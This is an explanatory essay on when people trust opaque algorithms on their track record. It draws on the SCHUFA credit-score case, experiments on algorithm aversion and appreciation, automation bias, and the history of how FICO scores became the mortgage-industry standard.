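# Trusting Opaque Algorithms on Their Record: Credit, Recommendation and Logistics Systems, and Whether Audits Survive Generality

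## What does it mean to trust an algorithm on its record?

Lenders use credit scores to decide on loans, investors use risk models, viewers and readers follow recommendation feeds, and warehouse staff and delivery drivers work to schedules from logistics software. Very few of these people could explain how the software gets from its data to its answer. A system is opaque when its users cannot follow how it turns input into output, because somebody keeps the process secret, because they lack the training, or because it is too complex for anyone to follow. People still act on the output of such systems, often only because the systems seem to have worked so far.

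*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes a German case that began with an ordinary loan refusal. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a private company that supplies German businesses with credit information, had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but would not say which items went into the calculation or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU was not convinced, because in its view the score normally determines whether and how a lender will deal with somebody.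 It also thought the lender could not explain the score to OQ, since the lender does not have the information either.

Suppose a loan officer at that lender sees the score and turns the application down. Neither the officer nor anyone else in the branch could derive the score. At best, they have seen over the years that customers with low scores missed more payments than customers with high ones. SCHUFA also relies on past behaviour when it produces the score. It assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the members of that group did. The refusal therefore depends on two inferences from past to future, one from the group's behaviour to OQ's and one from the score's earlier accuracy to its accuracy today. The officer can examine only the second, and only roughly.

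### Trust, reliance and dependence

The officer may follow the score without trusting it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research in fields from psychology to organisation theory, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose by it. The review treats reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may lead to action, but other things can intervene at each step. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. Some researchers prefer to define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, uses this definition. It also separates trust from the act of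 following advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people may also have to rely on a system they think little of. An officer whose bank forbids her to overrule the score must follow it on the next application whether or not she trusts it, so neither her trust nor her behaviour can be inferred from the other. This matters for reading the evidence, because questionnaires measure trust, while experiments on advice-taking mostly measure reliance.

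In the SCHUFA case, the lenders' behaviour had legal consequences regardless of what they felt about the score. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, the CJEU based its reasoning on a finding of fact that lenders drew so strongly on the score that an insufficient one led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The Court therefore treated the score itself as the decision, even though SCHUFA said its customers had the final say.

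Dependence is reliance that has become hard or impossible to give up. SCHUFA has since introduced a new score to replace six older industry-specific ones. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25 percent of the companies that used the industry scores have moved to the new one, and the company expects about half of its customers to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks can generally switch only after notifying their supervisor and obtaining approval. A bank that no longer trusted its old score would therefore have to complete a formal procedure even to move to another product from the same supplier. OQ never chose to act on the score, so she does not rely on it in any useful sense, but she bears the consequences of other people's reliance.

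### What the trust rests on

Lee and See sort the possible grounds for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it is and how often it achieves what its user wants. Process is how the system works, specifically whether its algorithms suit the situation and can be expected to achieve the user's goals. Purpose is why somebody built it and whether people now use it as the designer intended. For the loan officer, performance is the branch's experience with past borrowers, process would be the list of items and weights that SCHUFA withheld, and purpose is knowing that the score exists to predict whether people pay.

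Empirical trust is the willingness to rely on a system because of how it has performed, without understanding how it works. In practice, people usually make inferences about how it works anyway. A user who has seen good results tends to conclude that the method must be sound, and if she knows what the designer intended, she may guess at the method from that. Lee and See treat such inferences as a normal part of how trust forms. They can be wrong, and a user who infers the method from the performance has not gained a second, independent reason for trust, though she may feel she has.

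Trust with a single ground is also more fragile, according to the research on relationships between people that Lee and See review. This may hold for trust in machines too. If the score fails badly on a handful of customers, someone who knows how it works can ask whether the failure came from a mistyped entry or from a flaw that will affect thousands of others. The officer who has only the record cannot tell these apart, and may drop a good system over a fluke or keep a bad one because the failures still look few. Philosophers dispute whether reliability can justify belief when nobody has followed the reasoning. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that it can, under certain conditions.

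### Why the path is hidden

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. SCHUFA's old score was opaque to OQ and to her lender, but presumably much less so to the people at SCHUFA, who had the weights. Durán and Formanek, who quote and rework Humphreys's definition, add that a person may have no access to the steps, or may have access but be unable to check them.

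Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) separates three sources of opacity, and each calls for a different remedy. One is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The remedy is disclosure, either to everyone or, where the secret has commercial value, to an inspector who will keep it. SCHUFA has disclosed much of its new scoring method. It says the new score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria, and that consumers and companies see the same number. The law firm PwC Legal says the old method used about 250 data points. It also reports that, under the new criterion for payment disruptions, a person with none on file receives 264 points, while someone who has just settled one receives 100.

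Burrell's second source of opacity is a lack of training. Reading code or a statistical formula is a specialist skill, and disclosure doesn't help people who lack it unless someone teaches them or translates. This may explain some of the reactions to the new SCHUFA score. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, reports complaints from people whose rating had dropped from very good to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient" although, as they saw it, nothing in their finances or payment habits had changed. One of them, in Bavaria, found the drop neither transparent nor justified.

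These cases support only limited conclusions, since people who are satisfied with their score do not write to a consumer organisation.

Some of them also have a simpler explanation. As PwC Legal notes, old and new scores are not directly comparable, so a rating can fall because the scoring method changed. SCHUFA never published how the old score worked, so publishing the new one cannot show anyone where the difference came from. Much of what looks like a lack of training here is a result of that earlier secrecy.

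The remaining source of opacity is complexity. Even if a company published all of the billions of numbers inside a large neural network, and a trained engineer could read any of them, nobody could follow how they jointly produce an answer. Disclosure and education therefore help little. The developer can use a simpler model where one will do. Otherwise, people have to examine the system's behaviour from outside, as audits do.

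### Following it when it is right

Calibrated reliance on a system means following it when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. A person can fail at this by relying on the system too much or too little.

| | Person follows the system | Person overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Calibrated reliance | Under-reliance |
| **System is wrong** | Over-reliance | Calibrated reliance |

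Lee and See give examples of both errors from before machine learning was widespread. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit of automation.

Counting how often people agree with a system is not an adequate measure of reliance, as Raees and Papangelis explain in their review of 22 experiments. If a score is right 95 times in 100 and an officer always follows it, her decisions are very good, but she has not shown that she can tell good advice from bad, and she over-relies in each of the five wrong cases. To see whether the advice changed anything, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it, and 20 of the 22 experiments used a sequential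 set-up, in which the decision is taken in more than one step. When an officer opens a file with the score already on the screen, there is no record of what she would have decided without it. The participants in 20 of the experiments were also novices, so the results are less informative about people who use a system every day at work.

When researchers can count both over-reliance and under-reliance, the averages may hide large differences between situations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) observed teams playing a question-answering game in which they could consult two AI systems. The teams over-relied on the AI, giving up a correct answer for a wrong one, in 1.7 percent of the cases in which they had started out right. They under-relied on it by missing 3.9 percent of their opportunities for help. But over-reliance rose above 10 percent when both AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, and under-reliance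 rose to 64.5 percent when one of them confirmed a team's own wrong answer. The teams treated agreement as a sign of correctness even when the answer was wrong.

Credit scoring does not quite have an answer key, as such games do, because a score is a probability. A score that gives an applicant a 5 percent chance of default is not wrong just because that applicant defaults, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Scores therefore have to be judged across groups of borrowers. A score that implies a 5 percent chance of default is right if about 5 in 100 of the borrowers with that score default. This is only limited help to a loan officer deciding whether to overrule the score for one applicant.

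### Narrow and general systems

All this assumes that the system has one job. A narrow system is built for a defined task, with a known kind of input and a measurable outcome. A credit-scoring system, for example, uses payment records to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and after some years the bank knows who did. A general system, such as a large language model, can be applied to an open-ended range of tasks.

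*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides the systems that governments use into five classes. People write the rules for hand-coded systems, such as the software that checks eligibility for benefits in several American states. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still inspect them. The paper's example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical formula whose weights anyone with access can read. Black-box systems learn rules that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect. The fourth class is general-purpose systems, and the fifth is agentic systems, which are general-purpose systems that also take actions, for instance through software tools.

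The line between narrow and general systems runs between the black-box and general-purpose classes, and it depends on how developers trained the model. If they trained it directly for its task, it is a black-box system. If they first trained it for a general objective, such as predicting the next piece of a text, and somebody then adapted it to the task, it is general-purpose. Amazon's abandoned software for screening job applicants was narrow. It learned from ten years of CVs and marked down those that referred to women's colleges or sports. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was meant to guide business owners through local regulations, was general-purpose because it ran on outside companies' general models. Among other errors, it suggested that employers could legally take a cut of their workers' tips.

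Opacity and generality are different properties, although all general-purpose systems in this typology are black boxes. Rystrøm and colleagues note that hand-coded rules can run into the thousands and interact in ways no one can keep track of, so a narrow system may be opaque even without machine learning.

A large language model that a bank uses only to sort loan applications is a borderline case. The test counts the system as narrow because of its use, although its training is general, and there is a fair argument for going by the training instead. The bank did not build the model, does not control the data behind it, and may be tempted, as Rystrøm and colleagues warn, to rely on the provider's general benchmark results instead of running tests on its own applications. They blame the MyCity errors on a lack of such local testing. But a bank that did run those tests, for long enough and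 with measured outcomes, would have something close to the record of a narrow system, though the definition does not determine how close.

Lee and See describe trust as having high functional specificity if it reflects what each separate function of a system can do, and low functional specificity if it applies to the system as a whole. The distinction hardly matters for a credit score, which has only one function. But a user who has seen a language model give good answers on contract law may then ask it about drug doses, without knowing whether the earlier answers are any evidence about the doses.

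This raises the questions of how people and institutions go from trying out an opaque system to being unable to do without it, and whether the methods for checking narrow systems also work for general ones. Research on "AI" in general helps less with the second question than its volume suggests. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, published between 2019 and 2025, and found that 50 (55 percent) did not give enough detail to establish what kind of system they had studied. Nineteen papers studied black-box systems and 11 studied general-purpose systems. None studied an agentic system, although highly cited papers are bound to under-represent the newest work.

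## When do people follow an algorithm they cannot inspect?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from experiments in which a person makes an estimate, sees an algorithm's answer and can then revise the estimate. Researchers compare the first and final estimates to measure how far the advice moved the person.

The usual measure is the weight of advice. Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats next month. A forecasting program whose workings she does not know gives 140, and she settles on 130. Her weight of advice is the distance she moved, divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

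weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the program's estimate, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. People tend to discount advice from any source. Someone who hears the estimate of one randomly chosen person should generally average it with her own, which is a weight of 0.5. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) summarises earlier research in which people usually moved only 30 to 35 percent of the way towards the other estimate. To tell whether a low weight on an algorithm's advice reflects distrust of algorithms, we therefore also need to know what weight the same advice gets when it comes from a person.

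Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice, and it can go above 1. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, gives the example of a user who puts the chance of an event at 25 percent, sees an AI prediction of 50 percent and moves to 75 percent. Her weight of advice is 2. Logg and colleagues followed common practice and counted every weight above 1 as 1, so their averages include an overreaction like hers as if she had fully adopted the advice.

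In other experiments, people choose whether their own forecasts or the algorithm's will count. This choice is closer to deciding whether to adopt a system, but it doesn't distinguish someone who slightly prefers the algorithm from someone who would always follow it.

### Seeing the algorithm err

In the first study in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done, using application data such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, and a third made their own and also saw the model's. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their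 own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by using the model's forecasts, against $1.38 by using their own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across all five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it.

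The confidence ratings suggest why. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Participants who had watched only themselves fail were hardly less confident in their own forecasts than the control group (2.47 against 2.70), a difference that was not statistically significant. Many had also started with expectations that no forecaster could meet. In a later study, 1,036 people ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. Those new to the task expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to place about 17 themselves. The model placed 6 correctly, and people placed about 2.

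The participants saw that the model's record was better than the alternative's, and seeing it made them rely on the model less. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people trust an opaque system on its record. Seeing the errors one at a time seems to have put them off. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see its errors. A bank, for example, doesn't see a credit score's errors about applicants it turned away.

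The result has held up in several versions, though more strongly in some than in others. The researchers ran the airline study with 1,036 people as a replication because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In the smaller airline study before it, the drop was not significant among participants who had seen the model win. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger's forecasts than against their own. The aversion can be reduced, too. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

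### The same advice under two labels

The 2015 paper did not claim that people distrust algorithms in general, but later writers often cited it as evidence that they do. Logg and colleagues tested this general claim by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source. The advice was an average of many people's estimates, so they could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm.

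| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict the chart position of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from people, even though they knew almost nothing about how the algorithm worked. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a decision-making society's mailing list, to predict the dating result, and the researchers expected the opposite.

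People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that the human advice came from one person and the algorithm's advice from the estimates of 314 people. To be accurate, participants should have moved their own estimates about halfway towards the person's and essentially all the way towards the algorithm's. On average, they moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they under-relied on both, but more so on the algorithm.

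Logg and colleagues' results mostly agree with those of the 2015 paper when the conditions are the same. They reused the airline task but left out the stage in which people see the model make mistakes. 88 percent chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66 percent chose it over their own. Dietvorst's control groups had also either preferred the model or been indifferent. So people who haven't seen an algorithm's record tend to trust it, though less when the alternative is their own judgment, and they may stop trusting it after seeing its mistakes.

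People with professional experience behaved differently. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals in American national security, who made forecasts more often at work. The tasks included forecasting whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 and whether Britain would trigger its exit from the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people. When it was labelled as an algorithm's, they ended up less accurate than the public. I would not rely much on this last result, because it comes from only three forecasts and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12 percent chance to something that happened.

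### Claimed accuracy and observed accuracy

People who buy a prediction system often see an accuracy figure before they have used it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much such a figure affects whether people follow a model. They asked 1,994 people to predict, for 40 speed dates, whether one partner wanted to see the other again. After each answer, participants saw the model's prediction and could switch to it. Some had read that the model was right in 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of earlier cases, and others had read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions. Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80 percent.

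Before that screen, people who had read one of the two high figures switched to the model more often. The figure accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4 percent after it. In a follow-up with 757 people, some saw the model get only 55 percent right, and for them it no longer made a detectable difference whether the claim had been 60 or 90 percent. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied both the claimed and the observed accuracy. Observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model whatever the claim had been, but a claim of 90 rather than 50 percent still had some influence, even when the model had performed poorly.

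It is reasonable to keep some trust in a model's claimed accuracy after only 20 cases. A model that is right 90 percent of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13 percent of the time.

Yin and colleagues' participants reacted to a record more sensibly than Dietvorst's did. Individual changes in trust were consistent with people comparing the model's score with their own and trusting it more if it did better, unless it had fallen far short of its claimed performance. This is possibly because they saw only a total score, while Dietvorst's participants saw every miss, but neither team compared the two kinds of feedback directly. In the speed-dating experiments that Knowledge at Wharton describes, with 800 and 711 people, feedback on outcomes also affected trust, and did so more than explanations of the model. Some of those participants lost trust in the AI after a single failure.

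### What hundreds of experiments have in common

Two meta-analyses from 2025 pool the results of many such experiments. Both report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Here, a *d* of −0.50 means that responses to AI were half a standard deviation less favourable than responses to humans.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. People favoured AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27), but their preference for humans when either failed was stronger (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy,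 job interviews and medical diagnosis.

This explains the early experiments only partly. Watching a model err lowers people's opinion of its capability, which fits. But in the large airline study, seeing the model err reduced the share who bet on it from 63 to 55 percent even among participants who still thought it likelier than themselves to produce perfect forecasts. Personal treatment cannot explain that drop, since the forecasts were about states rather than individuals. Explaining a preference for AI by the belief that AI is better also risks circularity, because the two are nearly the same attitude.

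Personal treatment may matter more to the person being judged than to the person using the system. For example, a loan officer can be content with a score while the applicant wants somebody to look at her circumstances.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades of consumer research. On average, people were mildly averse to AI (*d* = −0.21), but in the most recent years the aversion came close to zero, particularly for judgments of competence and performance. The effects were also smaller in more realistic studies. Some of the decline may have occurred because researchers now ask about different products, so it does not prove that the same people have changed their minds.

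The two analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that AI appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. This clear contradiction is a reason for caution about the finer breakdowns in both analyses.

Aversion to algorithms also depends on circumstances unrelated to the algorithm's quality. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found a modest overall effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. One of the methods they consider most promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. This may well increase reliance, but it adds little evidence that the algorithm is right unless those others had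 checked it.

### Do people understand human deciders any better?

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) found that people overestimate how well they can follow human reasoning. This weakens one possible reason for preferring a human to an algorithm, that the human's reasoning is easier to follow. Online participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a judge assesses the risk of reoffending, a recruiter evaluates video interviews or a radiologist reads scans. Other participants rated their understanding of an algorithm doing the same job. Half of each group had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating.

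| Decider | Rating without explaining first | Rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's role | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's role | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's role | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the decisions lowered people's ratings of how well they felt they understood both human and algorithmic deciders, but much more for the humans, so most of the humans' apparent advantage disappeared. Nobody tested whether the explanations were correct.

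Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another human makes it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and others that ordinary people find it very difficult. Participants who heard it was easy overrated their understanding of the judge more than their understanding of the algorithm, while those who heard it was difficult showed no significant difference. Asking people to list how they differed from a radiologist also reduced the illusion of understanding.

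In a further experiment on recruiting, the illusion led people to trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones. Some objections to opaque algorithms may therefore overlook that human reasoning is just as hidden. That does not make the algorithms more reliable, and a person can at least answer questions about a decision, though the answers may be inaccurate.

### When the algorithm is good enough to stop checking

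In the experiments described so far, people mostly relied on algorithms too little. Research on cockpits and control rooms has long studied people who rely on automation too much. Automation bias is accepting an automated output without adequate checking. Complacency is failing to keep monitoring a machine that nearly always works, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did. In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey connected both problems to attention, which people direct elsewhere when a machine seems to be handling a task. They reported both problems among experts as well as novices.

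Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, offers a model of how this could make a better algorithm produce worse decisions. A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. A tool gives her a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and its precision is *a*. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that this one is good is

P(good) = *s*^(*a*−1) / (*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1))

The recruiter can follow the tool's signal or study the file, which takes effort but always leads to the right decision. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to her and avoiding the effort is worth 0.2. She will then study the file only if her risk of error without it is above 20 percent. If a candidate has a signal of 0.7 and the tool's precision is 2, the chance that he is good is 70 percent, so she studies the file. If the precision is 3, the same signal implies a chance of about 84 percent, so she follows the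 tool and is wrong in about 16 of 100 such cases. She still considers this the right choice, because avoiding the effort is worth more to her than removing the risk. But her employer, who wants the right decision, is worse off in these cases than with the less precise tool.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's mathematics score. Different groups of recruiters received AI recommendations that were perfect, about 85 percent accurate or about 75 percent accurate, and one group received none. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practiced with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

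In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters given the better of two imperfect AI systems judged applications less accurately than those given the poorer one. Those with the poorer system spent more time and effort on the applications, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and got better at working with the system. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* (quoted in Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*) that recruiters with high-quality AI also did worse than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's own summary claims only that they did worse than those with lower-quality AI.

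More experienced recruiters drove the effect. They could improve on the poorer system's advice, but with perfect recommendations they did worse than inexperienced colleagues. Logg's security professionals also lost accuracy by setting good advice aside. Experience seems to make people more willing to depart from an algorithm, which helps only if they have information the algorithm lacks.

Dell'Acqua's model implies that some distrust of algorithms improves decisions because it keeps people checking. This depends on the assumption that checking always gives the right answer. Dietvorst's participants would have done worse by checking, since their own forecasts contained more error than the algorithm's.

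### From single estimates to daily use

Dell'Acqua's recruiters did a paid task much like their usual work, but only for an hour, and Dietvorst's laboratory sessions took about 20 minutes. Neither is long enough for a habit to form or a skill to fade. Most participants in the other experiments were members of the public with no stake in the subject. In Yin's first experiment, a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer had no detectable effect on reliance, but Yin and colleagues warn that higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might affect it.

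Dietvorst's participants also learned the correct answer seconds after each forecast, while a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. If people avoid algorithms because they see them make mistakes, lending should produce little aversion. Complacency, however, can develop whenever nothing seems to go wrong for a long time. Over-reliance would therefore be the likelier problem in such work, although this cannot be established from the experiments. The smaller effects in realistic studies also suggest that laboratory experiments overstate how much people avoid algorithms elsewhere.

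People in these experiments could also ignore the algorithm and lose at most a small bonus, unlike staff whose employer has built other procedures around it. None of the researchers tested whether people who had worked with an algorithm for months could still work without it.

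## How did lenders and investors come to depend on credit scores and risk models?

By 2003, an American mortgage lender that ignored credit scores would have struggled to sell its loans, because nearly every other lender's loan files included a score.

Lenders came to depend on credit scores for three reasons. The scores had been shown to predict who would miss payments. Lenders also needed them to deal with business partners who all described borrowers by the same number. Finally, laws, regulators and buyers too large to refuse required them. Only the first is a reason to believe a score, since the other two can keep a score in use whether or not it is accurate.

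### Turning points into odds

Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, traces the American scoring industry to Fair, Isaac & Company, which began selling scorecards to finance companies in the late 1950s. It made each scorecard from one lender's own records of who had defaulted. The lender's staff added up figures on a printed card, and a manager could raise or lower the total that an applicant needed. A toy version might look like this:

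| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | none 60, one 20, more than one 0 |
| Age of oldest account | over ten years 40, two to ten years 30, under two years 10 |
| Share of credit limits in use | under 30 percent 40, 30 to 80 percent 30, over 80 percent 0 |

Suppose that among past customers with 100 points, ten repaid for every one who defaulted, and that every further 20 points doubled those odds:

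odds of repaying = 10 × 2^((points − 100) / 20)

An applicant with no missed payments, a six-year-old account and half of her credit limits in use has 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 points. Her odds of repaying are 20 to 1, so her chance of default is 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. One missed payment would lower her score by 40 points, which would reduce her odds to 5 to 1 and raise her chance of default to 1 in 6, or about 17 percent.

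The points come from comparing past borrowers who differed in one item but were otherwise alike. In this example, borrowers with one missed payment had a quarter of the odds of repaying that those with none had, so a missed payment takes off 40 points, 20 for each halving of the odds. The manager then chooses the pass mark. If a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $1,000, the lender breaks even at odds of 10 to 1 and should turn down anyone below 100 points.

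A clerk with the printed card could see how much each answer counted, but not why. Clerks could no longer see even that once lenders moved their scorecards into electronic systems.

### From one lender's card to a shared score

The law gave lenders a reason to prefer statistics to a loan officer's judgment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status in lending, and Congress added race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, still lets a lender count an applicant's age in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as the system does not mark down people aged 62 or over for their age. To qualify, the lender must base the system on samples of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it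 periodically. The regulation favoured lenders that could show a record, though it did not require anyone to use a score.

Bhide (2017) gives rules a larger role, arguing that American policy strongly encouraged lenders to rely on credit scores and that distinctive policies of this kind spurred securitisation (turning loans into securities for sale to investors). In his view, a general European dislike of market-based finance cannot by itself explain why the American market in such securities is trillions of dollars larger than Europe's.

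Bhide is referring to FICO scores, which Fair Isaac designed for the credit bureaus. A bureau collects repayment records from many lenders, so its score covers a person's dealings with all of them. The score leaves out income and occupation because the bureaus would find this data too expensive to obtain and keep reliable. Fair Isaac placed a separate formula at each of the three large bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, but all three produce a FICO score on the same scale from 300 to 850. A lender could therefore change bureaus and still interpret the score the same way. Poon cites an estimate that about 75 percent of Americans eligible for consumer credit had a FICO score.

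### How 660 became the line

Lenders first used these scores for credit cards and small loans. Their use for mortgages began with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the federal government set up to buy mortgages from lenders. The companies either kept the mortgages or sold investors securities backed by them. Both needed to judge loans that others had made. They issued long rulebooks and the industry graded loans from A to D, but lenders interpreted the rules differently, so one lender's A-minus loan could look much like another's B. Brokers, who earned a commission on each mortgage, also assembled the applicant's credit report from several bureaus and could "correct" it in the process.

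Fair Isaac at first wanted to build a mortgage score from these merged reports. Fannie and Freddie would not buy loans on that basis, because they knew brokers manipulated the reports. Other developers trained software to imitate human underwriters, the staff who decide whether a loan is an acceptable risk. The software was faster and more consistent, but it reproduced the underwriters' decisions instead of estimating the chance of default.

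Freddie Mac had enough mortgage records to build its own statistical model, and it could have fed the credit bureaus' raw data into that model. Instead, it used the ready-made FICO score as one input. According to Poon, Freddie Mac did not explain the choice even to Fair Isaac. It did want credit information that brokers could not alter, but it had not searched the bureau data for the combination of variables that best predicted mortgage default, so accuracy was only part of the reason it chose the FICO score.

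In a letter of July 11, 1995, Freddie Mac told the industry to treat a FICO score of about 660 as the minimum for a prime loan. Fannie Mae adopted the same minimum in October. Industry insiders thought it had no choice, because lenders were sending it the loans that Freddie Mac had already rejected. Freddie Mac's better screening made Fannie Mae's old rules more costly to keep, even though they were no worse than before.

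Private investors adopted the score through Standard & Poor's (S&P), which rates securities for default risk. S&P offered to validate the underwriting software that lenders used for loans outside the Fannie and Freddie market. It asked each developer for 10,000 to 15,000 randomly selected loans and 1,000 additional bad ones, and compared the software's predictions with how the loans had performed. This tested the software's accuracy, but S&P also used FICO scores as a standard when it judged the software, which put pressure on developers to include them. In 1998, about half of prime mortgages and 30 percent of non-prime ones had a credit score in their underwriting data, and by 2003 virtually all did.

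Credit scores remained a convention even after Fannie stopped using them to assess risk. When the secrecy of FICO scores became a political issue around 2000, Fannie removed them from its own risk model but still required lenders to submit them. Poon concludes that investors needed the scores to compare Fannie's securities with others. Lenders also seem to have treated people just above certain cut-off scores differently from nearly identical people just below them. Credit scores are spread smoothly across the population, but the number of mortgage borrowers jumps at those cut-offs.

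Lenders built further procedures around credit scores. *Credit Scoring and Loan Scoring*, from the PricewaterhouseCoopers Endowment for The Business of Government, describes how they also use scores to choose how to collect from borrowers who have fallen behind and to decide which loans to securitise. A lender that wanted to stop using scores would have to replace them in all of these procedures.

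### What the scores got right

The scores did have a record, since Freddie Mac's research found that borrowers below 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than borrowers above 660. This is strong evidence that the score ranked borrowers roughly correctly, but weaker evidence of how many would default in a different economy. If a recession triples everyone's odds of defaulting, the applicant with 120 points on the toy scorecard is still safer than the one with 80, but her odds of repaying are below 7 to 1 instead of 20 to 1.

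How much this matters depends on what the lender does with the score. Fannie and Freddie mainly wanted to keep risky borrowers out, and ranking borrowers correctly helps a lot with that. Subprime lenders, who served borrowers below the cutoff, used the scores to set prices, sometimes with hundreds of price levels. On the toy scorecard, a borrower with 80 points is profitable if each repaid loan earns more than $200, because five such loans then cover one $1,000 default. If the true odds are 2 to 1, the lender loses money on the whole group. Poon argues that the scores made large-scale subprime lending possible, although Freddie had brought them into the mortgage business to screen borrowers.

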